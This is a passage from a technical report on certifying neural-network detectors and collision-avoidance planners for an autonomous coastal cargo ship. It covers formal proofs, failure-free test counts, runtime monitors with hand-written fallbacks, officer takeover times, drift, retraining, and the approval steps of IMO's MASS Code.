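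Complete agreement with the reference table is guaranteed only at the table's grid points. The software rounds any other situation to the nearest grid point. The turning system has 41 values for the other aircraft's heading. If these are evenly spaced around the circle, they are 9 degrees apart, which is too coarse to apply a 5-degree boundary between head-on and crossing encounters. Other researchers proved agreement between grid points as well for an earlier safety net, but only at fixed speeds and for a single value of the time to closest approach.

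The main obstacle for ships is that no accepted reference table gives the right manoeuvre under the COLREGs. Aviation engineers calculated theirs from a mathematical model of encounters. If someone produced one for ships, a ship's computer could probably store a four-gigabyte table and use it directly, without a network. Any mistake in the table would also carry over into the safety net. A third ship would add four quantities to each encounter, so with 40 values for each quantity, the table would become 2.56 million times as large.

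### Proofs for ship planners

A collision-avoidance planner that receives a few numbers about each ship resembles the ACAS Xu networks, so a developer could check it with the same tools. For the coaster, one property might be that the planner never turns to port when a single power-driven vessel is one to three miles away, 30 to 60 degrees to starboard and on a collision course. The collision-course condition depends on several inputs at once, but the competition's standard format for properties has allowed nonlinear conditions since 2026.

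This would prove a property of a single decision. To prove that the whole encounter ends safely, the tool also needs equations for how the ships move, and it has to show that the coaster never leaves a set of safe states. The competition includes control problems of this kind with two to six variables. The coaster's encounters have five variables when there is one other ship and nine when there are two.

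Krasowski and Althoff restricted their learned planner to actions that their temporal-logic formulas allowed. The planner is therefore guaranteed to follow the formulas whatever the network has learned, even after retraining, and nothing has to be proved about the network. Engineers can use conventional methods to review the software that applies the restriction. This is a much better basis for assuring a learned planner than good average performance in simulation.

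The guarantee covers only the formulas, which leave out fog and fishing boats, among other things. The restricted planner can also satisfy every formula while steering straight at a kayak that the detector has missed.

### No formula for "ship"

A tool would need a definition of which pixel patterns show a ship to prove that the coaster's detector finds every ship. Requirements writers lack this definition too. Such a definition would itself be a ship detector, so the developer would hardly need a neural network.

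Researchers prove a substitute called *local robustness*. They take one labelled picture x and show that the answer stays the same for every picture x' whose values differ from it by at most a small amount ε:

for all x' with |x'_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i: label(x') = label(x)

The closest competition problem to a ship's detector uses a simplified object detector on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The tool has to prove that at least one box still identifies the same object after any small change to the picture. A picture of 640 by 640 pixels has about 150 times as many values, which makes the proof harder. The proof also covers only small changes to pictures that someone has already taken and labelled. If the detector misses a kayak in one of those pictures, a tool could prove that it still misses the kayak after every small change.

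Changes at sea are also rarely small in this sense. A slight camera movement can switch the pixels along the edge of a white hull from dark to bright. Another set of competition problems covers camera movement, with rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. A ship that rolls by one degree turns its camera about 4,000 times as far.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the pictures. In one group of competition problems, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The tool then proves that the network being verified estimates the distance correctly from the picture for every generator input in a small range. This replaces thousands of pixel values with five meaningful inputs. But the proof holds only for pictures the generator can make, so it wouldn't cover kayaks if the generator was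 trained without them.

### How many encounters without a failure

For the detector, and for the ship as a whole, the developer therefore has to estimate how often failures occur. Suppose each encounter has the same probability p of ending in a failure, independently of the others. The probability of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, the developer needs enough encounters that a system exactly at the limit would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C:

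(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 encounters without a failure. For any small limit p, the number needed at that confidence is close to 3/p. A coastal ship with 20 encounters a day would need 4.1 years to reach 29,956. If the developer decides in advance to allow one failure, the number rises to about 47,400.

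The same reasoning gives the operating time needed to support a failure rate per hour. The table shows this time for the limits of the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, again with 95 per cent confidence.

| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free hours needed | Ship-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 |
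| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,200 |

These are years of continuous operation, so a ship that spends half its time in port needs twice as long. If Japan's four certified ships all ran the same software without a break, they would reach the SIL 2 figure after about 85 years. A fleet of 100 would need 3.4 years, which is feasible for a widely sold product, but the evidence would come too late to justify the first installation.

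### When the encounters are not independent or typical

The calculation assumes that encounters are independent, but those on the same day share the weather, the light and often the traffic. In the extreme case, where all of a day's encounters pass or fail together, the developer would have to count days instead of encounters, and the coaster would need 29,956 failure-free days, or 82 years. The actual requirement lies between these two extremes, and the developer can estimate it from how strongly near misses cluster by day.

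The test encounters must also resemble those in service. Suppose the system fails in 5 per cent of encounters with kayaks and never otherwise. On a route where one encounter in 1,000 involves a kayak, the system's failure probability is 1 in 20,000 per encounter, which meets the 1-in-10,000 limit. On a holiday coast where one encounter in five involves a kayak, the probability is 1 in 100, so evidence from the first route would be misleading there.

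At one second per run, a simulator can complete the required 29,956 random encounters in a little more than eight hours. But the resulting limit applies only to the simulated traffic, sensors and ship, and scenarios chosen by a search for their difficulty do not count towards the total.

Finally, the software has to stay the same while the operating hours accumulate. Suppose ten sister ships operate continuously and the manufacturer retrains the detector every six months. Each version then accumulates five ship-years, or 43,800 hours. Even with no failures, this supports a limit of one failure in about 14,600 hours, well short of SIL 1. Fixing a fault after a failure also creates a new version, so the developer can't simply repair the network and keep adding hours to the same total.

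### A certificate for the failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes making such limits part of certification. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it applies. Then a tester measures whether the system complies, without needing to see inside the network. Separating these stages is sensible because it makes the acceptable risk a public decision, and a surveyor could repeat the measurement even if the manufacturer kept the network secret.

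The proposed measuring method gives a weaker guarantee than a proof. A tool called RoMA makes many small random changes to a picture and, for each, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to do so, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a score would cross the failure threshold. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over randomly chosen pictures of one class.

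Rare failures lie in the tail of the distribution, where there are few or no samples. Suppose one random change in 10,000 causes a different kind of error. A sample of 1,000 changes has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and the remaining scores could still look normally distributed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption of normality does not always hold, which is hard to reconcile with their claim of a "definitive" upper bound.

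In a comparison on the ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1 per cent and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That accuracy is encouraging for common failures, but if the 1 per cent means a percentage point, the error could be up to 100 times as large as a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000.

Averaging over pictures raises a similar problem. The second tool calculates its margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires n = ln(1/(1 − C)) / 2t² pictures for a one-sided margin t at confidence C. A margin of 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence would take about 150 million pictures, far more than the failure-free test needs. The tool also examines only pictures that the network classifies correctly. A detector that misses four kayaks in ten could therefore score highly on the other six, so a certificate would have to include the ordinary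 miss rate as well.

### Using earlier evidence to shorten the test

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) try to reduce the number of tests by choosing them better. Their example is an aircraft that lands by camera. The developer describes the operating conditions and how often each occurs, and a separate team keeps a test set that the developers never see. A sampling method then picks more tests from conditions where failures seem likely, and weights the results by how common those conditions are. For a ship that meets kayaks in one encounter in 1,000 at sea but in half of its tests, each failure with a kayak would count as 1/500 of a failure.

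This can save many runs when failures cluster in conditions that the developer has described. But the estimate depends on a statistical model fitted to the results, so it can miss a narrow group of failures between tested points, as in the Gaussian-process search described earlier. Wrong figures for how often each condition occurs would also distort the estimate directly.

Another way to shorten the test is to count evidence from before it began. In the simplest version of this Bayesian approach, the developer treats the earlier evidence as equivalent to m failure-free encounters and needs only 29,956 − m more. If the previous version of the planner completed 20,000 encounters without a failure, full credit would leave 9,956. But retraining may have introduced new faults. If each old encounter counts as only a tenth of a new one, the developer still needs 27,956. The test data do not determine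 the right fraction, and the developer benefits from a high one, so the surveyor should agree on it before the test starts.

A proof is better prior evidence because it applies to the current version. Suppose the developer has proved that the planner can't fail in the kinds of encounter that make up 90 per cent of traffic. The planner may then fail in up to 1 in 1,000 of the remaining encounters without exceeding the overall limit of 1 in 10,000, and 2,995 failure-free encounters of those kinds are enough. Collecting them in ordinary service would take about as long as collecting 29,956 mixed encounters, so the developer saves time only by producing them on demand, in a simulator or in staged trials.

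## Monitoring, fallback and updates in service

Since neither proofs nor failure-free encounters are likely to verify the coaster's detector completely, a developer can accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and limit the consequences. Simpler software, called a *runtime monitor*, checks the network's inputs or outputs while the ship is sailing and hands over to a conventional controller when a check fails. The monitor and controller can both be hand-written. The developer then needs strong evidence about these two components but can accept weaker evidence about the network.

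### Monitor, switch and backup

On the coaster, this could work as follows:

1. The learned planner proposes a change of course or speed.
2. The monitor checks the proposal, and the data behind it, against fixed conditions.
3. If the checks pass, a switch sends the proposal to the autopilot.
4. If a check fails, the switch connects the autopilot to the backup, a hand-written controller that follows the charted route at lower speed and uses radar to keep clear of other vessels.
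5. The system alerts the officer, who takes over or lets the planner resume once conditions allow.

Switching back after a handover needs its own rule. If the system hands over whenever measured visibility drops below 2.5 miles and switches back as soon as it rises above that, patchy fog could make it alternate every few seconds. Requiring visibility to stay above 3 miles for ten minutes before switching back would prevent this.

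The monitor must also act early enough for the backup to work. In the earlier crossing example, the coaster must start a 30-degree turn at least 6.8 minutes before the predicted collision to pass half a mile clear. If the backup can make only that turn, the monitor must reject any proposal to wait past that point, even though waiting is harmless in itself.

Unlike the safety nets described earlier, which store corrections for known errors, a monitor has to recognise trouble without knowing the right answer.

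### What the developer still has to verify

Let p be the probability that the planner fails dangerously in an encounter, d the share of those failures that the monitor catches in time, f the share of other encounters in which it raises a false alarm, and b the probability that a handover ends dangerously. The probability of a dangerous outcome is then

P = p(1 − d) + [pd + (1 − p)f] × b

Suppose the planner fails in 1 encounter in 1,000, the monitor catches 90 per cent of the failures, and 1 handover in 100 goes wrong. Over 100,000 encounters:

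| | No monitor | False alarms in 2% | False alarms in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner failures nobody catches | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Handovers | 0 | 2,088 | 10,080 |
| Handovers that go wrong | 0 | 21 | 101 |
| Dangerous outcomes | 100 | 31 | 111 |

If the monitor raised false alarms in 10 per cent of encounters, the ship would be safer without it. A high detection rate is therefore little evidence that a monitor improves safety unless the developer also reports the false alarms and the safety of the backup.

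Separate claims about the planner and the monitor take far less testing to support than a very low failure rate for the planner alone. At 95 per cent confidence, showing directly that the planner fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters takes 29,956 encounters without a failure. Showing that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and showing that the monitor catches at least 90 per cent of failures takes 29 failures, all of them caught. Together, these two results limit uncaught failures to 1 in 10,000 encounters, although the combined confidence may be only 90 per cent. The 29 failures also have to be typical of those at sea, and failures found by a search in a simulator may not be.

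Switching time affects the detection rate because an alarm that comes too late counts as a miss. Ten minutes' warning of the crossing ship leaves about three minutes for the monitor to react and the backup to plan its turn. A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring an alarm to persist before the switch acts, but this uses some of that time.

The backup also needs its own data. If it took vessel positions from the same merged list as the planner, both would miss a kayak that wasn't on the list. The backup would have to read the radar directly, including the small echoes that the coaster's hand-written code discards.

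### Four kinds of monitor

| What the monitor checks | Problem it could catch on the coaster | Problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| ODD limits | Fog, high waves, a stalled camera | A regatta on a clear, calm day |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Smoke across the whole picture | A small kayak in an ordinary sea |
| Disagreement between networks or sensors | A boat that radar tracks and the camera does not | An error that both share |
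| Rule violations | A turn to port in a head-on meeting | A vessel missing from the planner's list |

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor is the easiest type of monitor to verify, because it uses ordinary code to compare measured quantities with written limits. However, it can only check conditions that someone has listed.

Monitors for unfamiliar inputs are meant to fill that gap. A common method uses an *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress normal pictures and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar pictures badly, so a large error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Other methods compare the activity of the detector's own nodes with patterns recorded in training. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies runtime monitoring to aircraft that land by camera, cites work on both. In a 640-by-640 picture from a ship's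 camera, a distant kayak might cover 50 of the 409,600 pixels, or about 0.01 per cent, so it would barely change a rebuilding error averaged over the whole picture.

Disagreement is a useful warning only if the two sources fail for different reasons. If two networks each miss 10 per cent of kayaks independently, both miss the same 1 per cent. If the second misses half of the kayaks that the first misses, both miss the same 5 per cent, and two networks trained on the same pictures may do worse than that. Radar and a camera share fewer causes of failure. Another method needs only one network, which runs on a picture and its mirror image to check that the detection boxes are mirrored too. This is a *metamorphic* check, which tests whether a known change to the input has the expected effect on the output. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, cites Marmot, a metamorphic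 monitor for automated driving.

A rule monitor can use temporal-logic formulas like those of Krasowski and Althoff, and engineers can review its code with conventional methods. The monitor is probably the best protection against a badly trained planner.

A developer could combine all four monitors, but their false alarms would add up. If each monitor raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of encounters, together they could raise false alarms in nearly 4 per cent of encounters.

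### Experiments with monitors

The US Navy wants to use cameras and neural networks to track what happens on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework meant for this. Several networks classify each picture, and their outputs come with seven kinds of "trust" score, including an autoencoder's error and the distance to the nearest training picture. Another network, the manager, weights the outputs by these scores. A runtime monitor can then alert users, start retraining or shut the system down.

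The published tests used small greyscale images of handwritten digits, rotated by different angles, rather than pictures of decks. One network trained on 80 digits rotated by up to 10 degrees classified every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent at 90 to 120 degrees. In a separate test, an autoencoder's error tended to rise as the digits moved further outside its training range.

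These results support the idea of detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they also show that the network can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly. Digits at 10 to 20 degrees were outside the training range, yet the network got all of them right. A monitor set to reject everything outside that range would have raised a false alarm on each one. The developer has to set the threshold where the network starts to fail, which takes labelled examples of unfamiliar pictures. The manager is also a trained network, so this framework does not provide the simple, reviewable monitor that the argument for limiting a network depends on.

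Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025), in *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, trained one network to predict a vessel's movements over the next 60 seconds from the previous 60, and an autoencoder to flag abnormal predictions. They tested this on five simulated vessels with disturbances such as sensor noise, shifted rudder angles and sudden currents. On several vessels, two standard scores reached up to 99 per cent. One is the share of abnormal states the system rejects when it is set, by the usual convention, to accept 95 per cent of normal ones. At that setting, one normal state in 20 raises a false alarm. If the system checks one state a second, that is 180 false alarms an hour unless the software filters them.

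A minute's warning of a steering problem would be valuable, but Isaku and colleagues report no tests on a real ship. A motion monitor also cannot reveal that a kayak has gone undetected, because the coaster moves normally as it approaches.

### What the MASS Code expects

Under paragraph 8.3.2.2 of the MASS Code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether its current state of operation meets its ODD. IMO also lists a critical system exceeding its ODD, or being about to, as an example of an alert. An ODD monitor could satisfy both provisions, but neither expressly calls for detecting unfamiliar inputs, so a ship could comply and still fail to recognise the regatta.

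Section 8.4 covers what happens when the ship leaves its operational envelope. IMO expects designers to define in advance, in testable form, the conditions, actions and procedure for entering and leaving each fallback state. The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment, and the fallback state itself should not create an intolerable risk. The ship should also notify its crew and remote operators.

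Under section 8.7, those people should always be able and prepared to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". They should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation first. IMO sets no figure for "ample time", a phrase the COLREGs also use without a number.

### Fallback in a busy channel

Suppose the coaster leaves its operational envelope while making 10 knots in a narrow dredged channel, with a tanker half a mile behind it making 12 knots. The table assumes that the coaster changes speed instantly and that the tanker does not react.

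| Coaster's response | Closing speed | Time until the tanker reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at 10 knots | 2 knots | 15 minutes |
| Slow to 6 knots | 6 knots | 5 minutes |
| Stop | 12 knots | 2.5 minutes |

A stopped ship also drifts. A cross-current of one knot would carry the coaster about 30 metres a minute. If the edge of the channel were 100 metres away, the ship would go aground in just over three minutes. Anchoring would hold it in the tanker's path, and the COLREGs require ships to avoid anchoring in a narrow channel if they can.

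The better fallback is probably for the hand-written controller to steer the coaster slowly along the starboard edge of the channel to a waiting area outside it. This requires radar and satellite positioning, so it is unavailable if either has failed. The designers therefore need a list of usable fallback states for each stretch of the route, and should test each state from its worst starting point, such as full speed with a ship close behind. If a stretch has no usable fallback, the officer should take control before the coaster enters it. IMO allows the mode of operation to change between phases of a voyage, with the procedure and criteria written into the ship's *concept of operations*, the document that describes how the ship will operate.

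In *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), at least 11 people viewed each of 40 harbour scenes containing a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. In 45 per cent of the scenes, at least 60 per cent of the raters considered holding position acceptable. The pictures came from a small research vessel in a sheltered harbour, and the fires and signs were added with editing software. The figure is therefore not an estimate for cargo ships, but it is a reason not to make stopping the only fallback.

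The researchers also tested *vision-language models*, networks trained on pictures and text, which chose between holding position and up to 15 short paths. The best model made an acceptable choice in 68 per cent of the scenes, taking about 16 seconds per choice. With only 40 scenes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this result (52 to 80 per cent) overlaps with the interval for always holding position (31 to 60 per cent). In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the model's choices increased the distance from the fire by an average of 3.5 metres after a minute.

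The whole sequence worked in five live runs with diver's flags, from the alert through the short manoeuvre to an operator taking over by joystick. The researchers raised the alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path. In that time, the vessel would cover about 15 metres at one knot, but the coaster would cover 185 metres at 12 knots.

A model like this can respond to hazards that a radar-based backup does not recognise, such as a diver's flag. But it is a learned component, and the software that rules out unsafe paths relies on another network to tell water from everything else. Using it as the only backup would therefore bring back the verification problem that a backup is supposed to avoid. Christensen and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

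### How long a person needs to take over

IMO expects the override to be simple, independent of the system it controls, and able to give a person control immediately. Engineers can time that transfer with a stopwatch, but the evidence suggests that the person takes much longer to understand the situation.

Christensen and colleagues cite first experiments on highly automated inland vessels (Shyshova and colleagues, 2024), which suggest that people need more than 20 seconds to take over even in simplified situations. They also cite a survey on conventional merchant ships (Wróbel and colleagues, 2025), in which responding and regaining awareness took on the order of minutes, including the walk to the controls. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover Preliminary Results* (2025) explains such delays by the fact that people supervise highly automated systems poorly, because their attention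 drifts when they have little to do.

At 12 knots, the coaster covers about 120 metres in 20 seconds and 0.6 miles in three minutes. If a lookout first sees a kayaker at 0.9 miles, the coaster and kayak would meet in 3.7 minutes, so a three-minute takeover would leave about 40 seconds to avoid the kayak.

Supervising several ships makes this harder. In *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels*, Veitch and colleagues (2024) ran a simulator experiment with 32 volunteers, who were experienced navigators or gamers. The volunteers monitored one or three vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. According to Christensen and colleagues, people did worse with three vessels than with one, and the shorter window affected the outcome, particularly without decision-support software. Even the longer monitoring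 period was much shorter than a normal watch at sea, so the experiment may understate the loss of attention.

Handovers can also go wrong after the person has responded. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies and finds that unsafe actions by operators concentrate in handovers and emergencies. A remote operator may also be unreachable if the data connection is lost completely, which the Dutch research institute MARIN treats as a critical risk in a study of remotely operated inland ships. MARIN concludes that a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse unless the ship has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track.

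The provision that people should always be prepared to take over without risk is therefore hard to meet in the channel. If an officer needs three minutes to take over, a coaster that stopped when the alert sounded would be in danger from the tanker half a minute before the officer was ready. The fallback has to keep the ship safe for the whole takeover, so it should last longer than the slowest officer needs. The developer should measure takeover times with real officers, late in a watch and without warning.

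### When traffic or sensors drift

*Drift* is a change in traffic or sensors that makes an unchanged network less reliable, such as a new port of call with many kayaks or salt building up on the camera.

Drift is hard to measure because nobody labels the pictures a ship records in service. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure accuracy on live data, and used the trust scores instead. The coaster could compare the camera's detections with radar. Suppose that in the approval trials the camera confirmed 90 per cent of the vessels that radar tracked within two miles. If it later confirms only 84 per cent of 400 vessels in a month, the drop is unlikely to be chance, because random variation would rarely move the figure by more than three percentage points. With only 50 vessels, random variation could move it by about eight. After a real drop, someone would have to label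 a sample of the pictures to find out whether the camera, the traffic or the radar had changed.

IMO deals more directly with changes to the ship than with changes in its surroundings. Under paragraph 8.2.5, the company should re-evaluate the concept of operations after hardware, software, operational or management changes to the ship or its remote operations centre. An increase in kayaks on the same route would not obviously count as one of these changes. Paragraph 6.4.2 also mentions changes to "initial assumptions", which could include traffic, but it calls for repeating the relevant part of the risk assessment only if the concept of operations changes as a result.

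Annual surveys should include the records of autonomous systems where appropriate, which gives the surveyor a chance to notice drift. But companies only have to store logged data for 30 days. A company that kept only the minimum would have no earlier data for the surveyor to compare with the latest month, so it should also keep monthly summaries and a sample of pictures.

### Retraining and regression tests

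Goodman and colleagues tried to counter drift by automatically retraining the network on newer data as the digits rotated further from their original range. When the angle changed by 10 degrees per step, retraining made no significant difference. In a second set of trials, which they describe as changing more slowly, retraining with rapid replacement of old data kept accuracy higher. The two sets are hard to compare because the angles in the second increased by 5 to 20 degrees per step, and each result is the average of only three runs.

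As a safeguard, their framework also keeps two copies of each network, an active one that learns and a reserved one. The active copy replaces the reserved one only if it meets the performance standards and a person approves it, though the approval requirement can be switched off. On a ship, the company should leave that requirement on and send the new version for approval before anyone installs it.

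A *regression test* checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. The developer runs the old and new versions on the same examples and compares the results object by object, because equal totals can hide large differences. For example, if both versions detect 9,901 of 10,000 objects but have no misses in common, the new version misses 99 objects that the old one found, and those could all be kayaks.

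The developer should withhold some test data from the team that retrains the network, because retraining until a version passes the regression test turns that test's data into validation data. The monitor also needs retesting, since a threshold chosen for the old network may be wrong for the new one.

A new detector can also run on board alongside the old one, with the ship using only the old one's output. This is an inexpensive way to gather evidence from the ship's actual route. It works less well for a planner because, as with recorded tracks, other vessels don't react to the manoeuvres the new planner proposes.

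The MASS Code provides for an additional survey after major modifications. Paragraph 5.2.2.4 gives examples, including updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of a software system. A retrained detector could meet all three criteria but miss more kayaks than the previous version. The list is not exhaustive, so the Administration can still require a survey, but a manufacturer could argue that routine retraining is not a major modification. The Administration and the manufacturer should settle this at the first approval, for example by agreeing that any change to the parameters counts as a major modification.

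### Fixed-term or version-by-version approval

DNV (2023) argues that conventional certificates are poorly suited to AI. These certificates are usually valid for three to five years because mechanical and electrical systems degrade slowly. But an AI system can change within milliseconds, and each new data point could invalidate its certificate. DNV therefore calls for continuous validation in presenting DNV-RP-0671, its recommended practice for AI-enabled systems. DNV (2026) describes this as real-time monitoring, regular updates to the evidence, and reassessment of the risks and requirements.

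A manufacturer can reply that this describes a network that learns in service. Collecting data does not change a frozen detector, so an approval can apply to one version until the next replaces it. The additional surveys in the Code fit this approach. An approval can also have a fixed term and still be reassessed. Under *Article 44* of the EU AI Act, which is not specific to ships, certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the certifying body can extend them after a new assessment.

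The reply covers changes to the software and is convincing for a frozen network, but it does not address drift, on which DNV has the better argument. Frequent updates would also make version-by-version approval expensive, and each update would restart the count of failure-free hours.

A certificate could cover both kinds of change by naming the approved version and setting limits on drift. For the coaster, it might, for example, require the officer to take over the look-out and the company to inform the Administration if the camera confirms fewer than 85 per cent of radar-tracked vessels in any month with at least 400 of them. Paragraph 6.4.1 of the Code already allows operating conditions that maintain the level of safety agreed at approval, so the Administration would not need a new kind of certificate.

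## What regulators require before an autonomous ship may sail

Until 2026, a flag state that wanted to approve an autonomous ship had only general IMO guidelines on trials and on alternative designs. In May 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code as resolution MSC.595(111). Flag states now have a common procedure, but they still have to agree with each submitter on what a learned component must achieve.

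### Which ships the Code covers

The Code applies to cargo ships that fall under chapter I of SOLAS, which generally means ships of at least 500 gross tons on international voyages. The coaster qualifies because it measures 3,000 gross tons and trades between two countries. Japan's best-known autonomous ships fall outside the Code because Olympia Dream Seto carries passengers and Genbu sails a domestic route. IMO also excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and non-commercial government ships, but invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable.

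The Code applies to a ship of the right kind only if the flag state's Administration first considers compliance with other instruments "impracticable or insufficient". An officer on the bridge does not exempt the coaster, because the provisions apply to each autonomous function separately.

The IMO calls equipment autonomous if it can determine "control actions" without human intervention, and it counts acquiring and analysing information as control actions. The coaster's detector could therefore count as autonomous even if an officer chose every change of course. The planner fits more clearly because the adopted definition also includes decision-making. The draft definition in *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (Spain, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom and IACS, 2026) did not list decision-making.

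The adopted MASS Code assigns a mode of operation to each ship function, so a ship could have an autonomous look-out and a crew that moors it by hand. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, writes that the Code covers four degrees of autonomy, from decision support for a crew to a ship that runs itself, but these degrees come from earlier IMO work and do not appear in the adopted text.

### Goals without numbers

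The Code is *goal-based*. Each chapter on a ship function starts with a goal, divides it into functional requirements, and usually lists "expected performances" that would meet them. The goal of chapter 16, on navigation, is "to provide for safe navigation". One requirement is "adequate situational awareness", which means the system should continuously monitor all the information it needs and predict how the situation will develop. Another is that the system can avoid collisions in accordance with the COLREGs without creating a new situation with an "intolerable risk". IMO defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, so someone still has to decide which risks are tolerable.

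The Code, including its annexes, does not mention machine learning, neural networks or artificial intelligence, although MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* describes it as supporting "AI-enabled" ships. The Code sets no minimum recall, detection distance or passing distance, and no maximum failure rate. Its few figures concern matters such as ship size and how long companies must keep data (30 days). Annex 2 suggests that a ship's description could limit traffic to "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", but the submitter must fill in X.

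The overall standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". This is sensible, but it could mean either the level that existing rules aim for or the level that crews achieve in practice, when tired officers sometimes miss things. It is also hard to test. Suppose, for illustration, that officers on conventional coasters make a dangerous mistake in 1 of 100,000 encounters. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the autonomous coaster does no worse would take about 300,000 encounters without a dangerous mistake, or 41 years at 20 encounters a day. A ship could also meet the standard on average while being safer than a conventional ship around tankers and more dangerous around kayaks.

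### The five approval steps

IMO divides approval into five steps. They can overlap, and an Administration may accept a different process.

| Step | What the submitter provides |
|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | Concept of operations, first design documents, high-level risk assessment, draft *approval basis* (the requirements the ship has to meet) |
| 2. Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, division of tasks between people and software, list of departures from existing rules, verification and validation plan |
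| 3. Testing, simulation and other methods | Procedures before each test and reports afterwards |
| 4. Final approval | Final design documents, test evidence, a statement that the ship meets the approval basis |
| 5. Operation | Updated documents if the approved concept, assumptions or conditions change |

The second step matters most for a neural network. By the end of it, the design should be clear enough for the parties to set performance criteria that tests can verify. If the coaster's detector needs a minimum detection distance for kayaks, the parties should agree on it in this step.

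The verification and validation plan describes how the submitter will test the autonomous functions. Annex 1 lists eight things to consider:

- high-risk functions and components
- boundary conditions and safety requirements
- cybersecurity features that protect critical components
- incorrect and unexpected inputs, sequences and timing
- the system's reaction to faults and failures
- fail-safe modes and fallback states
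- operational procedures for the tests
- hazards that the tests themselves could introduce

Several of the listed items suit a learned component well. "Boundary conditions" supports tests just inside the ODD's limits, and "unexpected inputs" supports testing the detector on images of a regatta. But the list does not mention training data, the independence of test data or the number of tests. A plan to test the detector on 500 images and accept it at 95 per cent overall recall could address every relevant item and still provide almost no evidence of how well it detects kayaks.

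Agreeing the plan before testing should stop a developer from choosing limits to fit the results. However, IMO allows the plan and the approval basis to change in response to test results. Some changes will be legitimate, for instance if a trial reveals a hazard that nobody had considered. But the Administration should require a new risk assessment and new test data before accepting a lower pass mark.

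Under the Code, simulation can be part of the evidence but "should not replace full-scale testing". That rule guards against errors in the simulator, but the Code does not specify how many full-scale encounters are enough. Independent testing is optional. The submitter should consider periodic progress reviews by the Administration and any third-party verifier, but need not arrange them.

### Sailing before the tests are complete

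A ship cannot complete full-scale tests without going to sea, so an Administration may issue a *provisional certificate* for a limited period and area. The submitter must first test and verify the individual systems, and the Administration must accept any simulation results and the updated design documents. IMO also expects extra safeguards during the trial, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. For example, the coaster could sail with an officer who confirms every manoeuvre, even if the finished planner is meant to act alone.

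A provisional certificate is useful for collecting evidence, but a typical trial would be too short to demonstrate a low failure rate. A ship with 20 encounters a day would have about 3,650 in six months. If the encounters were independent and none ended in a failure, the developer could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,200 encounters.

The full certificate comes with a record of the ship's key systems, operating limits and fallback states. The form has columns for each system's function and description but none for its software version. An Administration that wants to approve a specific version of the detector should write the version into the description, so that a surveyor can later check whether it is still installed.

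### The software principles

Chapter 10 sets out eight principles for software. Five of them translate fairly directly into evidence for the coaster.

| Principle | What IMO expects | Evidence the developer could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | A defined ODD, and no use beyond the concept of operations | Measurable limits, with tests just inside them |
| Reliability | Testing and assurance over the whole life cycle | Regression tests for each version, regular comparison with radar |
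| Safety and security | Control of hazards and vulnerabilities throughout service | A risk assessment covering missed kayaks and manipulated images |
| Accountability | Software that auditors can trace to those responsible | Records of who labelled the data, trained the network and released each version |
| Controllability | People who can check the system's accuracy and override it | Raw radar and camera displays, timed takeovers |

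The reliability principle partly fills the Code's gap on drift. It covers the "continued effectiveness" of software, which can decline when traffic changes, so an Administration could cite it when asking for regular checks.

Controllability is difficult because an officer can check a false alarm by looking out the window, but when the detector misses a kayak, nothing on the screen prompts a check. A light showing that the detector is running would not show whether it is accurate.

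The remaining principles, on explainability, robustness and bias, use common AI policy terms whose meaning for a neural network is much less clear.

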